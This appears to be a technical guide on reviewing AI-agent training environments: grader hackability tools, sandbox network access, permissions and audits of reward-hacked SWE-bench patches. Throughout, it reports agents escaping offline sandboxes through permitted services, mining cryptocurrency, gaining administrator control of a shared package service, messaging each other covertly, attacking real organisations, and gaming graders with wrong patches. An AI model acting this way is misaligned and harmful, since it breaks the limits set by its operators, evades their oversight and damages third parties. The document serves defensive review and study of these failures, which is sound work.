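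Twenty answers is a small sample. If ten of them are wrong, and the grader accepts one in 20 wrong answers of the kind the agent writes, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the grader would reject all ten and the check would miss the flaw. An agent can improve the odds by reading the code and targeting likely weaknesses. But written answers are poorly suited to finding flaws that depend on what an agent does in the sandbox, such as FrontierSWE's writable score file.

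The overall rating is a weighted average of only the checks that ran. The sample audit has a rating of 8.7 out of 10 even though two of the six checks did not run because the user had not supplied a model. However, failing any one check fails the whole audit.

### envfuzz

hinanohart, in *envfuzz*, takes a different approach, with a fixed catalogue of cheating strategies in place of an agent's judgement. The tool is at an early stage, and hinanohart intends it for authors to run before they publish.

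The tool first records the rewards for an honest correct answer, an honest wrong answer and no answer. It then tries strategies of four kinds. These are submitting little or no work, earning credit for format alone, exploiting rewards for keywords or length, and exploiting information or trust that the environment exposes. Several detectors examine the results, and envfuzz combines their scores *s* using a formula called noisy-OR:

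S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_k)

Two detectors with scores of 0.3 each give a combined score, S, of 0.51. The tool flags an environment as hackable if S is at least 0.5 and the extra reward from cheating is reliably above zero. hinanohart says the scores are useful only for ranking, and S is not the probability that an environment is hackable. hinanohart also says that a search that finds nothing never proves an environment safe, because it covers only the exploits in the catalogue.

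In the published results, the program caught all seven hackable environments and raised no false alarms on the five sound ones. All 12 are small artificial environments included in the project. hinanohart designed them to exercise the same four kinds of strategy, so the results mainly confirm that the program works as intended. Even if the seven had been a random sample of real hackable environments, catching them all would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 65%.

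The current release is of limited use for shared agent environments. Its automated tests do not cover real verifiers environments or environments where agents use tools, and browser environments are out of scope. Its protection against hostile packages works only at the Python level, and hinanohart warns that code designed to escape it could succeed. Any trial run of a hostile package carries the same danger.

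There appear to be no published error rates for either tool on real environments. A user therefore cannot use a clean result to estimate how likely an environment is to be sound.

### Coverage of four questions

Before reusing an environment, a trainer needs to know whether it runs, whether its reward is right, what it can reach over the network and what its permissions allow.

| Review | Does it run? | Is the reward right? | What can it reach? | What may it do? |
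|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub upload tests (removed) | Yes: installation, loading and a short trial | Only if the author's own tests covered it | No | No |
| Hub bounty review (2025) | Yes | Partly: some rebuilt benchmarks had to match known scores | No published criterion | No published criterion |
| Prime Intellect's review instructions (May 2026) | Yes: installation and five trial tasks | Yes, mainly by reading the scoring code | No | No; only checks that required keys are present |
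| OpenEnv's validate command | Partly: files, start-up and interface | No | No | No |
| RFC 008 (proposed) | Yes: image build, start-up and a short training run | No; tests only whether a model can learn | No test listed | Only declared limits on processor, memory and storage |
| rlenv-audit | Yes | Yes, with about 20 synthetic answers | No | No |
| envfuzz | Not its purpose | Partly: searches for four kinds of exploit | No | Not yet; a detector for side effects is planned |

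## Reviewing network access

No current registry review covers what a sandbox can reach over the network, so checking this is left to whoever reuses the environment. Many environments run their sandboxes offline, mainly to stop agents from looking up published solutions. "Offline" usually means that the agent cannot open web pages of its choice. The run still depends on other connections, including some to services that have internet access.

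### What an offline sandbox still connects to

The model normally runs on servers outside the sandbox, but agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex often run inside it and contact the model service directly or through an intermediary server. Blocking that connection would stop the agent. According to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*, which covers agents in automated workflows, even the setting that disables all external access leaves the connection to the model open.

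A harness can avoid this by running outside the sandbox, where it calls the model and sends only commands into the sandbox. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes this approach in its evaluation system, Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a Hawk sandbox doesn't have the model service's key or address, so it can run without any outbound connection.

A sandbox may also be offline for only part of a run. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes this arrangement for Codex cloud, where setup scripts have full internet access and the agent has none by default. Installing software often requires a connection, but whatever the setup downloads is still there when the agent starts. For example, a setup script that fetches a fresh copy of a project could restore later commits that someone had removed from the image.

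Some tools run outside the sandbox. *Sandboxing*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that switching off a container's network affects only the processes inside that container. In Inspect, AISI's open-source harness, custom tools that run in the main evaluation program keep their internet access, and so does the web search tool.

A reviewer therefore has to trace each permitted connection to the service at the other end and find out what that service can fetch:

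- The model service may retrieve outside content while it handles a request.
- Tools on the model provider's servers, such as web search or code execution, use the provider's internet connection.
- A package index may offer later releases of the project that the agent is repairing, with the fix included. The server that relays packages can itself be the weak point, as in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that GitLab (2026) describes.
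- A web cache can hold copies of pages from sites that the sandbox cannot reach.
- Tools on the host machine use the host's connection.

### The August 2026 finding and its fixes

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* reported that a model in a supposedly offline test had obtained public web content through a permitted service.

The company had been preparing to test synchronous monitors, models that watch an agent during a run and can stop it. To get a baseline, it first set a task that should have been impossible, which was to recover a code word that the researchers had removed from the agent's sandbox. They expected every model to fail, and planned to add tools gradually and design the monitors around what the models then did.

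Prime Intellect tried GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Kimi K3 at several levels of reasoning. Only GPT-5.6 Sol Pro succeeded, in one run at its highest level. Prime Intellect does not give the total number of runs, so the success rate is unknown, but even a very low rate would matter over a long training run.

The researchers checked the records for access to anything beyond public material and found none. They also examined open-source inference servers, the programs that run a model and answer requests to it. Several had related weaknesses that a malicious user could have exploited to reach other systems. The servers' developers have since addressed these weaknesses. Because there was no shared channel for such reports, Prime Intellect contacted several evaluation organisations, including METR and AISI, before publishing. These organisations test preview models with reduced safeguards,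 so a gap in their sandboxes could be especially serious.

The post lists these versions and changes:

| Software | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| verifiers | 0.3.1 | Allowlists and denylists also cover provider-side tools and remote fetching |
| Inspect | 0.3.255 | Similar restrictions |
| Inspect SWE, a companion package of coding agents | 0.2.70 | Similar restrictions |
| TensorRT LLM | 1.3.0rc15 | Remote fetching off by default |
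| NVIDIA Dynamo | 1.4.0 | Remote fetching off by default |
| SGLang | 0.5.18 | Optional allowlist for remote media |
| vLLM | 0.11.0 | Equivalent optional allowlist, available before the finding |

After updating SGLang or vLLM, the operator still has to set the allowlist. Prime Intellect recommends securing the inference servers used for internal training as well as public ones. Trainers could easily overlook the internal servers, since no outside customer connects to them.

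Inspect now has strict defaults for agents that run inside a sandbox. As AISI's *Agent Bridge* explains, Inspect withholds tools that run at the model provider unless the evaluation explicitly grants them. It logs a warning each time it withholds one, because a missing tool would otherwise look the same as one the model chose not to use. It also refuses requests that would make a machine outside the sandbox fetch a file for the agent.

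The verifiers library is designed to keep more of these tools available. According to Prime Intellect's current documentation, it converts the task's allowlist into the format that the provider's search tool uses. If it cannot do this without allowing extra sites, it disables the tool.

The harness and the inference server provide these protections. An environment that requires an old version of verifiers may run without them, and the same package can be offline in one installation but not in another. The reviewer should therefore record the versions and settings of both programs.

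### Unexpected traffic during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, an open agent model. The team also released the software it used: ROLL for training, ROCK for running sandboxes and iFlow CLI as the harness.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of severe alerts about traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and activity that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a mistake in its outbound rules or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times across several runs.

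The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. They were not part of any task's instructions, and no task required them. In one case, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. It also used some of the processors assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency.

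A general security firewall detected this during training. The researchers say the first signal did not come from their training curves, and it did not come from a review of the environments either. Their review procedure for new programming tasks includes no network check, though it is thorough about graders. It uses a reference solution to confirm that each task is solvable and a separate model to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

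ROCK can apply separate outbound network rules to each sandbox, which a small intermediary program enforces. The traffic still reached the cloud firewall, so a reviewer cannot treat a feature in the sandbox software as evidence that a particular run was isolated.

The team responded by sorting the incidents into categories and building training tasks with planted hazards, together with examples of safe behaviour. These measures change the ROME model but not the sandbox, so anyone who trains a different model on the released software would have to set and check the network rules themselves. The account doesn't give the number of episodes, so readers can't use it to estimate how often to expect such behaviour.

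### Reading the declared configuration

The easiest way to review network access is to read the settings. Harbor, the common format for terminal tasks, makes this fairly easy. Harbor's *Network Policy* lists three modes: full access, no access, and an allowlist. Authors can set one mode for the whole environment and others for the agent's work and for grading. Each task has its settings in a standard file, so a short script could list the modes for thousands of tasks and flag those with full access.

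Settings that do not mention the network are harder to interpret because defaults differ. *Internet access*, from the sandbox rental company E2B, documents the opposite default from Hawk's. Inspect's default depends on whether the environment includes its own Compose file, which describes a set of Docker containers and the networks between them.

| Where the sandbox runs | Internet access if the settings do not mention it |
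|---|---|
| Inspect with Docker, using the configuration that Inspect generates | Off |
| Inspect with Docker, using the environment's own Compose file | On |
| Hawk's standard Kubernetes sandboxes | Off |
| E2B | On |
| Codex cloud | On during setup, off for the agent |

In Inspect, a custom Compose file replaces the whole generated configuration, including the line that turns off the network. An author who adds a file only to give the container more memory can therefore give the agent network access by accident. Under Hawk, the same file would leave the agent offline.

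Network access also depends on whose settings take priority. At Hawk's standard isolation level, the task's own files decide what the sandbox can reach, so the author of a shared environment can allow network access from someone else's machines. At the strict level, the person running the evaluation lists the permitted destinations, and Hawk ignores or rejects any further access the task requests. METR recommends the strict level.

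Moving a task to another harness can change its network rules. Harbor does not run a task if the chosen sandbox provider cannot enforce the requested network mode, which is safer than continuing with a weaker one. The verifiers library can run Harbor tasks but does not yet support every network setting. When the agent and grader share a sandbox, the agent's rules still apply during grading, even if the task's author specified different rules for the grader.

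For these reasons, a reviewer should read the final configuration that the harness produces as well as the files in the package. METR similarly tells users to confirm, for sensitive runs, that the final list contains only the destinations they intended. Even if the reviewer reads the configuration perfectly, it shows only where the sandbox is allowed to connect. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the configuration correctly recorded that web access was off.

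### Testing connections from inside

A reviewer can also start the sandbox and try to reach outside addresses from it. This tests whether the written rules are enforced, and would catch a Compose file that leaves internet access on. Hawk does not yet run this test automatically before an evaluation, so its users have to run it themselves.

The test has to run under the same conditions as the agent. Many sandboxes are online by design during setup, so a test at that stage would raise a false alarm. A test on a laptop with Docker is weak evidence of how well a training run on rented sandboxes is isolated, because each provider enforces isolation in its own way, as METR notes.

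The choice of test program can also affect the result. When a strict Hawk sandbox has an allowlist, its traffic normally goes through a proxy, a server that forwards approved requests. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as some Java clients, cannot reach even the approved sites, so a reviewer who tested with one would conclude that the sandbox was more isolated than it is. The opposite error is possible in one of Hawk's less restricted configurations, where the proxy accepts every connection before contacting the destination. A test that only checks whether a connection opens would then show every address as reachable, including ones that do not exist. It is safer to check whether any content comes back.

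Testing direct connections would not have revealed Prime Intellect's problem, because ordinary websites were unreachable from the sandbox. The reviewer also has to test what the permitted services will fetch, and can only do so for the services and features they know about. A pass covers only the provider's current features. If the provider later adds a tool that can browse the web, the sandbox's settings will not show the change.

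### Comparing traffic with the declared list

In the third kind of review, auditors record the connections that agents make during real attempts and compare them with the list of permitted destinations. This can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, as happened with ROME. Auditors should make the record outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter it.

After a run, GitHub's workflow tool lists the domains that its firewall blocked and the number of requests to each. The guide presents this list as a troubleshooting aid and suggests which group of sites to allow next, such as Python's package sources after blocked requests to the Python package index. Following these suggestions is convenient when a run has failed, but it can gradually widen the allowlist, and each addition gives reviewers another service to trace.

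Hawk's proxy keeps a more detailed log that includes the address of each request and the rule that allowed it. The log can lose entries, and METR says that enforcement does not depend on it. Some configurations with unrestricted internet access have no proxy, so the least restricted runs can lack a request log.

A short trial will probably miss rare behaviour. If an agent makes an unexpected connection once in 1,000 attempts, watching 100 attempts gives about a 10% chance of seeing it. The model also changes as it trains, so later versions may produce different traffic from the original. The comparison therefore has to continue throughout training.

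Even continuous monitoring can be slow to raise an alarm if it is not designed for agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which testers deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag it until 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all runs within an hour.

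Internet access was open, so there was no short list of permitted sites to compare the traffic against. Connections to GitHub would not have stood out anyway, because programmers and coding agents use it constantly. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

Allowlists have a similar weakness, because a permitted destination can receive data as well as supply it. METR gives the example of an agent uploading data to a package index. Hawk's proxy reduces this risk by limiting requests to most approved sites to the types normally used for reading, but an agent could still put information in the web address it requests. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports research showing that an approved server could pass data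 onward while the sandbox's own traffic looked normal.

A list of destinations would not have revealed the problem Prime Intellect found either, because it would have shown only connections to a service that every run needs. The researchers discovered the problem because they had removed the answer from the sandbox, so a single correct submission led them to investigate. A reviewer could include a few such impossible tasks in a trial run. A correct answer would reveal a leak even if every recorded connection was on the allowlist, but repeated failures would not prove that the sandbox was closed.

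## Reviewing permissions, credentials and tools

Permissions limit what an agent can do inside the sandbox and on the systems that network rules let it reach. The usual standard is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in a 1975 paper on computer security. An agent that fixes bugs needs little more than permission to read and edit one project's files and run its tests.

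A reviewer can't judge permissions from the package alone, because the environment's author sets only some of them, for example by having the agent run as an administrator. Whoever runs the training adds others, such as a login for a package server or a folder for collecting results, and may not think of these as part of the environment.

### Listing what the agent can use

The reviewer lists everything within the agent's reach and compares it with what the task needs. For a bug-fixing task whose required software is already in the image, the comparison might look like this:

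| What to list | What the task needs | What to question |
|---|---|---|
| User account | An ordinary account | Administrator rights |
| Writable files | The project's folder and a temporary folder | Scoring scripts, score files, software that the grader uses |
| Host folders | Usually none | Any folder the agent can change or that other runs share; the host's container controls |
| Shared services | None | Any service that keeps data from one run to the next |
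| Stored credentials | None | Every password, key or token |
| Tools | Running commands and editing files | Every further function |

The agent's account matters because Docker, a widely used container program, runs software as the administrator, or root, unless the author or operator names another account. An author can therefore give the agent full control of the container by not choosing an account. The agent can then alter anything the grader later uses in that container. Root access in the container doesn't give the agent control of the host machine, but it makes a flaw in the container software more dangerous.

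The list of writable files should also cover the services that the agent uses. In its August 2026 technical report on a security incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare the outputs with its own. A flaw in the setup also let it write files where the hidden copy was. The agent used this access to obtain the original, submitted an exact copy and earned the reward. A reviewer who listed only the writable files in the agent's own container would have missed this flaw.

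For each credential, the reviewer needs to know what it permits, which other runs use it and how quickly someone can cancel it. Prime Intellect's review instructions include a check that the keys an environment needs are present. Least privilege also requires checking that no other keys are present. Keys can be in start-up settings, in configuration files or in an older layer of the container image, where they remain even if a later build step deletes the file that contained them.

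A tool's name gives little idea of what the tool can do. A package service has to provide packages, but it may also store uploads, fetch files from other servers and offer administrator functions. A shell gives the agent every program in the image, so there is no short list of functions to review, and the reviewer has to restrict the account's permissions and the installed software instead. A tool's access also depends on where it runs. Inspect's custom tools, for example, run outside the sandbox and have the same access to files and keys as the main evaluation program.

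In another of OpenAI's training tasks, the agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make the post's update time match a given date, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its sandbox, found that its browser had root privileges, used them to change the time and received the reward. A reviewer could have found the missing function by comparing the instruction with the interface, and the excessive privileges by checking which account ran the browser.

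### What automatic scans find and miss

Nobody can inspect thousands of packages this closely by hand, but static scanners can do part of the work. They read files without running them and look for known bad patterns. Hadolint checks Dockerfiles, the recipes for building container images, and warns if an image's final user is root. Trivy checks container settings, searches for stored keys and compares installed software with databases of known vulnerabilities. Bandit reads Python code and flags problems such as calls that run text as code.

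Scans like these could have found both parts of the AgentBench flaw. Running a container with administrator rights and access to the host's container controls is a well-known mistake, and so is running text as code. But the scanners would report these as separate warnings, and a reviewer would have to notice that the text came from the agent. Some scanners can trace data from an untrusted source to a dangerous call, but someone first has to configure them to treat the agent's answer as untrusted.

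Logic flaws are harder to find because no single line is wrong in itself. WebArena's grader searches an answer for certain words, and FrontierSWE's harness reads a score from a file. Both operations are ordinary in most programs. They become flaws only when they reward something the designers didn't intend, and a scanner has no record of what the designers intended.

Scanners also miss anything outside the package's files, such as a login that the operator adds when the sandbox starts. If a scanner does find a key, it can't determine what the key permits or how many runs share it.

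False alarms are common too. Warnings about running code are routine because coding environments exist to run code, and some tasks need root access. A reviewer who sees the same warnings on every package may stop reading them. Scans are most useful for sorting a large collection by a few facts, such as root accounts, host folders and stored keys, so that people can review the packages with the worst combinations first.

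### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The models ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach an internal package service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Agents used the service to exchange messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass their tasks.

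A permission review could have found several of the underlying weaknesses weeks earlier. Many research workloads used the same login for the package service, so agents on unrelated tasks could interact through it, and nobody could revoke one run's access without affecting the others. OpenAI did not remove the shared login from new workloads until 5 and 6 July.

The login also gave agents more access than installation requires. OpenAI's timeline describes it as a reader's login, but by mid-May agents were using it to leave files with requests for one another, without exploiting any vulnerability. A reviewer could have discovered this write access by logging in and trying to save a file.

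Narrowing the login would not have been enough, however. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents could use the main message board in July with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The package service was not designed to isolate users, so agents could see traces of each other's activity even before they began to communicate. To close that channel, OpenAI would have had to give each run its own copy of the service or install the packages in advance.

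Missing files made some tasks impossible. On 8 May, a training task asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which the sandbox could not reach. The agent tried to get outside the sandbox through the package service and failed. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the package service asking for it. A short script could have listed the links and file names in each task and tested them from inside the sandbox.

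ExploitGym had a similar problem. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Some may only be very hard, but METR notes that others are impossible because no one can exploit the specified vulnerability, which the benchmark's developers did not intend. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

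(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A few deliberately impossible tasks are useful in a short, closely watched trial because a correct answer reveals a leak. In a long run that nobody is monitoring for leaks, tasks that are impossible by accident can lead agents to look for other ways to get the answer.

Staff also received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the service unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed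 its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents had reached the internet again by the next day.

Finding a problem is of little use unless teams have a rule for when to stop a run. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

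The delay also affected what the models learned. The research model that drove most of the July activity had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that agents had probed the infrastructure more often as training went on. Some had earned rewards by doing so, as in the browser example. A model can therefore learn a habit from an excessive permission in one environment and carry it into another.

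Automatic scans would have helped in only part of the incident. The main flaws in the package service were previously unknown, so no vulnerability database listed them. But on 19 July, agents took control of one of OpenAI's own machines through a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Scanning the host could have revealed this flaw, but scanning the container image would not have, because containers use the host's kernel.

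### Other misconfigured test environments

Two more disclosures that summer involved Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular also let an OpenAI model break into a real website with the same name as the task's fictional target.

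The incidents at the two labs came from the same testing environment, and in both cases the instructions told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which is a good reason not to accept a supplier's written assurance as evidence. The connection was open whether or not an agent used it, so a simple test from inside the sandbox could have found it.

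### OpenAI's redesign

After the July incident, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had also removed other potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time instead of only when it needs them. The company began to require stronger sandboxes for running code written by models and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, which includes many graders.

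Even so, an internal model briefly reached the internet in September through another misconfiguration. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

OpenAI published its new design on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), agents now practise searching and browsing on stored copies of real web pages. The scope of each task determines which tools, files and services an agent may use. Agents meant to work together can share particular resources, and the system keeps everything else separate. This applies least privilege task by task, as the Agent-Eval Checklist recommends.

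The isolation has several layers. On Linux, a restricted container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, so an agent that escapes the container still doesn't control the physical server. Around the server, firewalls limit connections, and identity rules limit which cloud services each account can use. OpenAI intends these outer controls to hold even if an agent has taken over the server.

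OpenAI then had its own models attack the boundary. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that these tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that models process. In some tests, researchers gave agents full control of a server in a separate copy of the system, which let them check whether the outer layer worked by itself without waiting for an agent to defeat the inner ones.

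The tests revealed weaknesses. The system needs some outside connections to collect measurements, keep logs and verify identities. According to Huxiu, one agent turned an approved connection to the measurement service into a route to the internet, which is the same kind of problem as the one with the package service. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems its tests uncovered. According to KSL, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said the day before the October announcement that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

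### How much applies to public environments

Nearly all this evidence comes from the private systems of large AI developers and their testing partners. OpenAI ran many agents at once on a shared service, with reduced safeguards and a research model it had trained to be unusually persistent. Someone who runs a public environment on one rented machine may have no shared service and will often be training a weaker model. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents in public environments misuse their permissions.

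Some of the flaws would still be distributed with a package. Impossible tasks and missing files are part of the task collection, so every user receives them. A container image can include a browser that runs as root. AgentBench, a public benchmark, already showed that excessive permissions occur outside private systems.

Shared logins and internal services belong to whoever runs the training, so reviewing the package cannot reveal them. They can become a problem when a public environment needs to download software, because the trainer may connect it to an existing package service and login. Each trainer therefore has to do this part of the review, even if others have already checked the package.

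Kitson reports that OpenAI also contributed security patches to the Linux kernel, Moby (the open-source project behind Docker), and the sandbox programs gVisor and Kata Containers. Trainers who use this software get these fixes only when they install the updated versions.

### When a task needs the permission

Some tasks need broad permissions. OpenAI offered package installation and limited browsing because some of its research depended on them, and a task about configuring a server may require root. If a reviewer removes a permission that a task needs, every honest attempt fails, and the agent may look for a way around the restriction. In the spreadsheet task of 8 May, the block on internet access worked as intended but made the task impossible.

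The reviewer can often replace a permission instead of removing it. The builder can install packages while preparing the image, so that the agent does not need access to a package service. A task that requires root can run in its own disposable virtual machine, where the agent has full control but cannot reach shared services or stored keys.

Stored web pages can replace live browsing for many tasks. Their content also stays fixed, which would avoid the kind of failure that occurred in OSWorld when websites changed after its release. But a task is impossible if its answer is on a page that nobody saved, so someone has to confirm that each task can be completed with the stored pages.

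A reviewer can test whether a permission is necessary by removing it and running a known solution. Large collections require many runs, since testing six permissions one at a time on 1,000 tasks takes 6,000. The results can also be misleading for coding tasks, because applying a gold patch requires only editing files and running the tests, while an agent that doesn't know the answer may need to install a debugging program or reproduce the bug first. A trial with a capable agent better shows whether the task is still practical without the permission.

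OpenAI says it reviewed its research workloads one by one after the July incident and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A small team reusing a public environment would find it much easier to leave out unneeded services and keys before the first run, when no training depends on them, than to remove them later.

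## Testing graders by running wrong solutions

An environment with a closed network and minimal permissions can still reward incorrect work. The most direct way to check a grader is to submit wrong solutions and see whether any pass. The tools rlenv-audit and envfuzz do this with short synthetic answers. In a coding task, a wrong solution is a change to a real software project, and it can be hard to tell whether a change that passes the tests is wrong.

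### How Rajan's audit works

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in this way. Rajan counts a task as hackable if its tests accept a patch, or code change, that behaves differently from the gold patch. Revisions after the paper's first release in June 2026 corrected several of its main results.

The patches come from an attacker, a language model told to cheat. Rajan first used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each task, the model receives the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, with a note that it must not submit that fix. It proposes up to three patches and rates its confidence in each. Rajan ran the patches rated 7 out of 10 or higher through the benchmark's grader. Of 127 patches, 25 passed, covering 14 tasks.

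That would make 14 of 49 tasks hackable, or 28.6%, the figure in the first version of the paper. But a model told to cheat sometimes submits the real fix, so Rajan compares every passing patch with the gold patch, first by text and then by behaviour.

The text comparison ignores spacing, comments and one trivial difference in style. It removed five patches that were copies of the gold patch. On three of the 14 tasks, only copies had passed, so 11 tasks remained and the rate fell to 22.4%.

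For the behaviour comparison, a second model writes a short program that calls the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and marks whether the bug report describes each one. The program runs twice on the project with the gold patch, and Rajan discards any input whose result changes between the two runs. The program then runs once on each remaining patch, which counts as different if its result for any input differs from the gold patch's. Of the 20 patches left, 18 differed from the gold patch. All 11 tasks kept at least one patch that differed.

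Some of the 18 are obvious cheats. One applied the required change only while certain test functions were running, and another returned the value from the test for every input of the same type. Others are harder to judge, because a patch can differ from the gold patch on an unusual input and still be a reasonable fix. Rajan read the patches and found a clear hack on only eight tasks (16.3%). Only four tasks (8.2%) had a patch that differed from the gold patch in a case that the bug report describes.

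The same 49 tasks therefore give a rate of 8%, 16%, 22% or 29%, depending on what counts as a hack. Readers also need to check which version of the paper a figure comes from. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, still gives 28.5%.

None of these rates describes the whole benchmark. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order and dropped one whose gold patch failed in the test setup. The remaining 49 come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if they had been a random sample, finding 11 hackable tasks among them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 36% for the true rate.

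### Why a rate needs its attacker named

Rajan then ran the same prompt three times with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model found hackable tasks at more than twice the earlier rate, although the tests had not changed.

| Attacker | Tasks where a patch passed | Tasks where a passing patch differed from the gold patch | Tasks where it differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
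| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 31 to 33 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 22 to 28 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, so it means little unless the attacker is named. It also depends on the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different tasks (71%) across all three. A low rate from a weak attacker with few attempts is therefore poor evidence that an environment is sound, especially if the model in training is stronger than the attacker.

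The rate also depends on what the attacker can see. An agent in training normally can't see the gold patch, so the 32.0% in the bottom row is closer to what it could find. But the text comparison matters even more when the gold patch is hidden, because the model doesn't know which fix to avoid. Sonnet 5.5 submitted the real fix in 28 of its 91 passing patches in that case, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see part of the gold patch. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. The model may also have remembered some fixes from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce gold patches or exact task wording for some of these tasks.

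Rajan also looked for signs of the flaws in public results. Across 134 models and agents submitted to SWE-bench, the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack had pass rates nearly 29 percentage points higher than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because hackable tasks must be ones an attacker can pass, and those tasks are easier for everyone. Hackable tasks stood out from other passable ones only after Rajan pooled the three runs, and the effect was modest. The original list of 14 tasks also showed a gap in the expected direction for 123 of the 134 submissions, even though it contained three mistakes, so agreement with a leaderboard can't replace checking the patches.

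How often a grader can be fooled also differs from how often models fool it. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 9 of 112 tasks (8%) in DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark. Rajan then reviewed 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models with downloadable results on that benchmark and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Both figures are minimums, because a hack counted only if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed, and the review left other suspicious patches unresolved.

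### Wrong fixes in public training data

The same comparison works on patches already used as training examples. SWE-smith released 5,016 trajectories that it had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. It kept each one because the patch passed the task's tests.

Rajan extracted patches from 3,973 of these trajectories, and 280 matched the gold patch. From the rest, the audit took one trajectory per task in 12 projects and obtained a result for 873. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the gold patch on a case the bug report describes. A model then reviewed each difference under fixed rules and judged that 6.9% of the 873 were wrong fixes. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as changes in output order or format.

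A similar audit covered 485 patches in five projects, taken from the trajectories behind another coding model trained on R2E-Gym. Of these patches, 16.7% differed on a case in the bug report, and the model classified 5.4% of the 485 as wrong fixes. Rajan had also attacked R2E-Gym's tasks directly, but only 16 gave a usable result. Between two and four of those were hackable. The exact number is uncertain because that run did not save the full patches.

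The wrong fixes can have serious faults. One removed security checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of a program's 589 language modules. A third recognised the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a table.

Many wrong fixes are ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive, in which the agent actively exploits leaked information instead of benefiting from a gap in the tests. The 6.9% includes both ordinary mistakes and reward hacking, so it is not the share of trajectories in which an agent set out to cheat.

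The figures have other limits:

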